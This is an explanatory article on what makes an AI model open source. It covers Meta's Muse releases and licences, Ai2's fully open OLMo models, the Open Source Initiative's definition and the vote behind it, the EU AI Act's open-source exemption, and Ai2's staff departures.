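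Meta began with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August. It has 30 billion weights and was distilled from the larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face (2026). Meta put it under Apache 2.0, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Hugging Face called Meta one of "the OGs of open source LLMs", but Dent (2026), in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*, put "open source" in quotation marks. Apache 2.0 meets OSI's rules, so the quotation marks make sense only if an open-source model needs more than a suitable licence.

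Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October it instead published the weights of the previous version, Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, 2026, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*). The model, renamed Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion weights, and Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model to date.

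Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new Muse Model License, which Meta used this time instead of Apache 2.0. The licence is free for many developers but has "limited commercial terms". If the others have to pay because of their size or line of business, it breaks the same OSI rules as Llama's did.

The choice may also matter in Europe, where the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements. Kitson presented Muse Spark Open as a way to benefit from the exemption, but noted that it is for truly open-source models without systemic risk. Glimmer looks like a much better candidate because it is smaller and has an Apache licence. Meta has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said that it generally does not open-source its most advanced technology,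 for security and performance reasons.

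## Training data, OLMo and the Open Source AI Definition

A permissive licence covers only the files a developer chooses to publish. For example, Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which did not oblige it to publish the model's training data. Ai2 publishes both the data and the code for its OLMo (Open Language Model) series. OSI's volunteers used OLMo as one of their test cases when OSI had to decide how much data and code an open-source model should include.

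### What Ai2 released

Ai2 released the first OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 1 February 2024. It also published the training data and evaluation tools, and released all the code, weights and checkpoints under the Apache 2.0 license, according to VentureBeat's *Truly open source LLM from AI2 to drive critical shift*. Each model had more than 500 checkpoints, according to Data Phoenix's *The Allen Institute for AI has released OLMo 2*.

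Willison noted at the time that the data, called Dolma, was mainly Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's free e-books and a large collection of code. Ai2 released it under a separate licence that it had written itself. That licence was restrictive, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, and Ai2 later replaced it with a permissive one.

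GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI promises new insights into large language models* reported Ai2's claim that no other open model of OLMo's scale came with its pretraining data and training code. EleutherAI had released both for Pythia, whose largest model was bigger than OLMo. But the Pile, Pythia's pretraining data, went offline after a copyright complaint, so the claim may have been true when Ai2 made it.

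OLMo 2 followed later in 2024 in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Ai2 then added a 32-billion-weight version, which it said beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. That version needed only a third as much computing as Alibaba's similar Qwen2.5-32B, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open-source LLMs*.

Olmo 3, released in November 2025, added models that reason step by step. Its pretraining data is about 6 trillion tokens selected from a cleaned collection of 9 trillion, which Ettinger and colleagues also published. Few people can train on that much text, so there is a sample of 150 billion tokens for smaller experiments.

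### Tracing, checking and rebuilding

A researcher with access to the training data can look for the origin of something a model wrote. The simplest way is to search for long runs of words that appear in both the output and the data. A match is only a clue, because the model may have learned the same thing from many other pages.

Tracing an ability to its training data is harder than tracing a sentence, because there is no exact text to search for. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, and a co-author studied which training data gave Olmo its ability to reason about social situations. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that writing about people's relationships, with plenty of dialogue, had an outsized influence. Ai2 has an interest in publicising this result, but nobody outside Meta could attempt the same study on Llama.

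Researchers can also check whether a test's questions were in a model's training data. A program breaks each question into short runs of words and searches the data for them. This method misses translated or reworded questions, but it gives far better evidence than the guesswork that followed Llama 4's release.

Ettinger and colleagues describe a case where access to training data mattered. Researchers studying reinforcement learning on open-weight models had found that meaningless rewards could improve test scores as much as rewards for correct answers. One possible explanation is that the test questions were already in the models' training data, so almost any further training helped the models reproduce the answers. To rule this out in their own experiments on Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning questions and the earlier training data.

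Rebuilding the model is possible but expensive. Training Olmo 3 Think, the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to:

1,024 × 24 × 56 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

The $2.75 million includes restarts after crashes but not the research needed to find a good recipe. An outsider can skip most of that research because Ai2 has published the recipe, but would still need the $2.75 million. Ai2's newest fully open models are much cheaper to experiment with. *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights.

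### Olmo 3 against open-weight models

Ai2 updated its reasoning model to Olmo 3.1 in December 2025 and tested it against open-weight models of similar size. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 39.0 | 10.6 |
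| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 36.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

Olmo beat Qwen 3 on seven of the 16 tests and lost on nine. It beat Gemma 3 on all 16, but that comparison favors Olmo because Gemma 3 does not reason at length before it answers. Ai2 also chose the tests and ran them itself. Even so, Olmo came close to Qwen 3 after training on about a sixth as much text, so publishing everything does not seem to have reduced its quality much at this size. That finding does not extend to the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, which has almost 90 times as many weights as Olmo 3.1.

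### Wiggers and OLMo

Wiggers covered the first OLMo for TechCrunch in February 2024, under a headline that listed the data separately from the models. He may also have covered OLMo 2. *Non-profit organization Ai2 releases new LLM competitive with Meta's Llama*, a news item that seems to have been copied from elsewhere, cites TechCrunch for the view that OLMo 2 met the criteria for open-source AI. It does not name the reporter, so it is weak evidence of how Wiggers described the model. He left TechCrunch five months before Olmo 3 came out.

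Wiggers now works for Ai2. In *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026), posted on 30 November 2026, he announced the small models on Hugging Face from an account called Ai2Comms. This may be the communications job he left TechCrunch for, though the post does not give his start date. Nothing indicates that the prospect of a job influenced an article he wrote 16 months before he left. But he now writes about Ai2's models on the institute's behalf.

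### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. The definition extends the freedoms to use, study, modify and share from software to AI systems.

OSI also had to decide what counts as the source of a model, and settled on three parts:

- **Weights**, on terms that OSI approves.
- **Code**, meaning the complete source code for training and running the model, including whatever the developer used to filter the data.
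- **Data information**, detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

To meet the data information requirement, a developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how they were selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list all the data that are publicly available or available from third parties, including for a fee, and state where to get them. The same requirements apply to anything called "open source weights", so a company cannot avoid them by claiming that only the weights are open source.

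The definition does not explicitly require developers to publish the data itself. However, the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that data anyone may copy and reshare "must be shared", and lists "all legally shareable data" among the required parts. The difference matters to a company that pays people to write training examples. It could lawfully publish them, but under the definition alone, a thorough description might be enough.

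An earlier draft required enough information to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The final version dropped those words and added the lists. Neither version specifies how similar two systems must be to count as substantially equivalent, and an outsider might have to spend millions of dollars building a system to find out.

### How a vote ranked the components

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began coordinating work on the definition in 2022. It later set up four working groups, each of which examined one AI system and voted on which components people would need to exercise the four freedoms. OSI then compared each component's votes with the mean for all components. According to OSI, a component was "required" if it received more than twice the mean and "likely required" if it received between 1.5 times and twice the mean. It was "likely not required" if it received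 between half the mean and the mean, and "not required" if it received less than half.

Suppose people cast 80 votes on eight components, so that μ is 10. These numbers are invented.

| Component | Votes | Multiple of the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 23 | 2.3 | Required |
| Weights | 21 | 2.1 | Required |
| Code for running the model | 16 | 1.6 | Likely required |
| Training data | 8 | 0.8 | Likely not required |
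| Documentation | 4 | 0.4 | Not required |
| Test results | 3 | 0.3 | Not required |
| Test data | 3 | 0.3 | Not required |
| Sample outputs | 2 | 0.2 | Not required |

The outcome depends partly on how long the list is. If OSI added four components that nobody voted for, the mean would fall to about 6.7. With the same votes, the code for running the model, which got 16, would become "required", and training data would rise to 1.2 times the mean and no longer be "likely not required".

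The rule also meant that fewer than half the components could be rated "required", however many the voters considered essential. If k of the n components each got more than 2μ votes, where μ is the mean number of votes per component, together they would have more than 2kμ. There are only nμ votes in all, so k must be less than n/2.

In the vote, the volunteers ranked the training data below the code for training and for processing data. OSI takes this to mean that the code matters more to people who want to modify a system. That is plausible, but the ranking is much weaker evidence of what people need in order to study a system.

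Besides the vote, OSI held public meetings, revised several drafts, and aimed to win endorsements from at least five people in each of six groups, including developers and people affected by AI decisions.

### The argument over the data

A year after the release, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that the critics Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, were still unconvinced. One of the main complaints from the open-source community was that OSI had not required open training data. Some also doubted that the term "open source" could apply to AI at all, or feared that OSI would weaken it until it was useless.

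Critics fear that without the training data, engineers might be unable to trace errors like the hospital model's repeated mistake with a drug dose. Data information could tell the hospital's engineers that the developer had used web pages about medicines, and how it had filtered them, but they could not find the outdated leaflet by searching a description of the data. They could use the list of public sources to download the pages again, as long as nobody had changed or deleted them since.

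OSI answers that developers often cannot lawfully share what they trained on. Privacy law protects patients' records. European copyright law allows training on protected works but not redistributing them, according to All Things Open, which runs the conference where OSI launched the definition. The rules also differ between countries. The Pile led to a lawsuit in the United States but appears to be legal to share in Japan, and OSI asked whether a model trained on it would be open source only in Japan. Some developers have no assembled dataset to share because they use federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on separate computers.

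OSI says that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, while closed competitors could train on almost anything. In the Open Source Initiative's announcement (2024), Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla similarly warned that a purer standard that no developer met could backfire. "No developer" is too strong, since OLMo and Pythia had already met something close to that standard, though both came from nonprofits. Stella Biderman, whose group had published the Pile, also supported the definition.

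OSI's case is convincing for medical records, but it does not justify withholding data that a developer could lawfully publish. Requiring developers to publish all the data they lawfully can would address most concerns on both sides. The FAQ describes such a rule, but OSI did not write it clearly into the definition.

Other developers object that the definition already requires too much. Wiggers covered its release for TechCrunch, but accounts by others report Meta's response and little of his own assessment. According to Nover's *What is open-source AI anyway?*, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that "there is no single open-source AI definition" and that earlier definitions did not capture the complexity of today's models. People from Meta had taken part in OSI's process, though in a personal capacity.

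A stronger reason for developers to dislike disclosure is that a list of training data helps copyright owners decide whom to sue. OSI acknowledges this problem and suspects that closed developers trained on the same questionable material found in the Pile and Dolma, but this is much harder to prove when a company publishes nothing. A company might keep its data secret to avoid lawsuits, but its model is still harder to study without that data.

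### Three models under the definition

OSI's volunteers tested the definition on several models. The table compares OLMo with Llama 2 and Mixtral, which Mistral released under Apache 2.0 without disclosing its training data.

| Requirement | OLMo | Llama 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on open terms | Yes | No, because of Meta's limits on users and uses | Yes |
| Complete training code | Yes | No | No |
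| Data information | Yes, and the data itself | No | No |
| Volunteers' verdict | Passed | Failed | Failed |

OSI said that open licence terms would not be enough for Meta's Llama or Mistral's models to qualify as open source without information about their training data. Pythia and Google's T5 were among the other models that met the definition. BLOOM, from a large research collaboration, came close, but its licence restricted its use.

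While the definition was still a draft, OSI said that Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, would fail under any licence because its developer had not shared information about its training data. In its later FAQ, OSI says Falcon would probably pass if its legal terms changed, but does not explain the difference.

OSI calls these results a learning exercise, not certifications. It reviews legal documents but will not rule on individual models, so companies and journalists have to apply the definition themselves. Data Phoenix did so in 2024, calling OLMo one of the few models that met the definition. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which maintains a standard for technology that serves the public, said it would build on the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) describes a conference in Amsterdam where OSI staff discussed the definition's first ten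 months and its future. Version 1.0 was still current in December 2026.

### The exemption in EU law

The EU's AI Act sets an easier test. Article 53 spares developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

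Under the AI Act, the developer of an open-source model doesn't have to publish the training code or data. Like other developers, it must publish a summary of the training content and follow a copyright policy, but the summary can be much less detailed than the data information OSI requires. A model like Mixtral could therefore count as open source under the Act and fail OSI's definition. Llama's licence is a problem under both, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also rule out limits based on the number of users.

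The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per weight for each token of training text. For Olmo 3's larger model, with 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text, this gives:

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

That is about a tenth of the threshold. A fully open developer that tried to match the largest models would probably cross the threshold and lose the exemption, no matter how much it published.

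### The departures from Ai2

A lack of money is likely to stop Ai2 well before the law does. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced his departure in March 2026, and its board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Microsoft soon hired Farhadi and three other leading figures, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led OLMo, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*.

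By May, at least ten people had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft, according to GeekWire. Six of them were among the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3. Nathan Lambert, another core contributor, left Ai2 in June, according to AI Engineer.

Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Paul Allen's instructions, was also moving from giving the institute an annual budget to funding individual proposals. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that they expected the foundation to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The foundation said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that it was still developing its own strategy.

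Ai2 is still part of a five-year, $152 million project, backed by Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation, to build open models for science. In October 2026 it announced the release of new code for training large models. The same month it published a post titled "Open-sourcing AstaBrief", about a model with 8 billion weights that it described as open-weights.

The departures harm the existing models less than they would at a closed company, because anyone can continue the work from the original team's data, code and checkpoints. Improving on the models still takes people and computing power, and the largest Olmicro model has less than a tenth as many weights as the larger Olmo 3 model. Groups outside Ai2 also make fully open models. Ettinger and colleagues tested one from the LLM360 project, the 70-billion-weight K2-V2, which scored higher than Olmo 3.1 on graduate-level science and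 general knowledge.
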